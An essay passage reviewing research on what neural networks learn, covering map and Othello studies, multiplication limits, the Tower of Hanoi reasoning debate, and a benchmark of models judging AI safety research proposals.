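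This result is mixed for the models-needed view. Pearl was right about a function fitted to good routes, since fitting them requires learning little about what lies off them. But the same type of network learned the map when it was trained on routes that went everywhere. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. A network trained on championship games failed as soon as they forced unusual moves, while one trained on artificial games made almost no mistakes. Expert examples may be a poor way to teach a function what to do after something has gone wrong.

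### Multiplication

Nouha Dziri and colleagues made a similar argument about arithmetic in *Faith and Fate* (2023). GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 percent of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4 percent of the time. They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication examples. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included all the written steps.

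They concluded that such models piece together fragments of calculations they have seen before instead of learning a general procedure. Some fragments are easy to learn. The last digit of 347 × 28 depends only on 7 × 8, so a model can get the final 6 right without being able to do the rest. Shortcuts stop working for the middle digits, which depend on many products and carries.

The diagnosis was right about those models but applied less to networks in general than many readers assumed. The much smaller GPT-2 Small later learned nine-digit multiplication when its training gradually removed the written steps, so size wasn't the obstacle. When Yuntian Deng tested OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, it multiplied numbers of up to about nine digits fairly well, while GPT-4o struggled beyond four. Accuracy still fell on longer numbers, as it does in addition.

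### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known dispute of this kind began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They gave four puzzles to models that reason in writing, and gradually increased the size of each puzzle. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 disks, 255 for 8 and 1,023 for 10.

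The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles got larger. As they neared that point, they wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, yet it went wrong after about four moves in a river-crossing puzzle that takes only eleven. The Apple researchers suspected that the web contains few worked examples of the larger river-crossing puzzles.

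Critics found two faults within days. Alex Lawsen, in a partly joking reply that listed Claude as an author, pointed out that the longest solutions wouldn't fit into the models' output limit. He also noted that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of people with a boat that holds three, yet Apple had marked the models wrong for not solving it.

The second objection is correct, but the first explains only part of the result. If a move takes about ten tokens, a 12-disk solution needs about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the limit of 64,000, while a 13-disk solution needs about 82,000. But the models were already failing at around eight to ten disks.

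Much of the collapse could simply come from slips piling up, as in long addition. If a model gets each move right 99.5 percent of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle, its chance of a perfect solution is

5 disks: 0.995³¹ ≈ 86%

8 disks: 0.995²⁵⁵ ≈ 28%

10 disks: 0.995¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.6%

The score drops sharply even though the model's method hasn't changed. This doesn't explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles, which looks more like stopping before the puzzle is solved.

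Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025). When the researchers left out the unsolvable river puzzles, the models easily solved some with more than a hundred pairs of people. But the models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they had to produce only a few moves at a time, so the output limit was only part of the problem.

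In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length, to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). An ordinary program gave the model the strategy and the current position, asked for the next move several times, and accepted a move only when it led the others by enough votes. The system is a hybrid, because the network made every move but the program kept track of the puzzle and filtered out errors.

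Apple's paper "The Illusion of Thinking" didn't test people on the Tower of Hanoi. Gary Marcus, who welcomed the paper as support for his own views, admitted that many people also make mistakes with eight disks. He added that we should expect more of a computer, since conventional programs have solved the puzzle for decades. That's a fair standard for choosing a tool. But if a person who loses track at move 150 can still reason, the same mistake doesn't prove that a model isn't reasoning.

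In the Tower of Hanoi results, the models could state the method and write a correct program for it, but they were unreliable at carrying it out hundreds of times in a row. The remedy is some form of checking. I don't think the models lacked a model of the puzzle or enough data.

### Choosing between research proposals

A program can check the answers to all these tasks, which makes it possible to generate millions of training examples or to reward a model for being right. A program can't check whether a research idea is worth pursuing. Baig, Joren and Benton tested models on this kind of judgment in *TASTE* (August 2026), using 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' choices 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people.

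With 92 pairs, 60 percent means about 55 agreements, while guessing would give 46 on average. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce 55 or more agreements about 4 percent of the time. Since this was also the best of several models, the evidence that it had any judgement of this kind is fairly weak. The human figure corresponds to about 71 agreements, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

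Newer models didn't do better. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two of them scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation only if a model agrees with the experts on about 36 or fewer of the 92 pairs. If a model reliably scores below chance, it must be responding to some difference between the proposals, but in the wrong direction. For example, it might choose the more ambitious plan where the experts choose the more feasible one.

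The labels are an uncertain standard. People match them only about three quarters of the time, and the labels record what experts think of a proposal, not how the research turned out. There is no particular reason to think a model is right when it disagrees with the experts, though in principle it could be, and the same generation of models does extremely well in mathematics, where a proof checker can show whether a proof is correct.

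Missing data seems the more likely cause. Researchers carry out few of the proposals they consider, results take months or years, and failed projects often go unpublished, so a function has little to learn from. Experts may also have a better model of how research goes wrong, built from their own failures, and a test of agreement can't separate the two explanations. Explicit methods are not yet an alternative, because nobody knows how to write a solver or simulator that can determine which of two research ideas is better.
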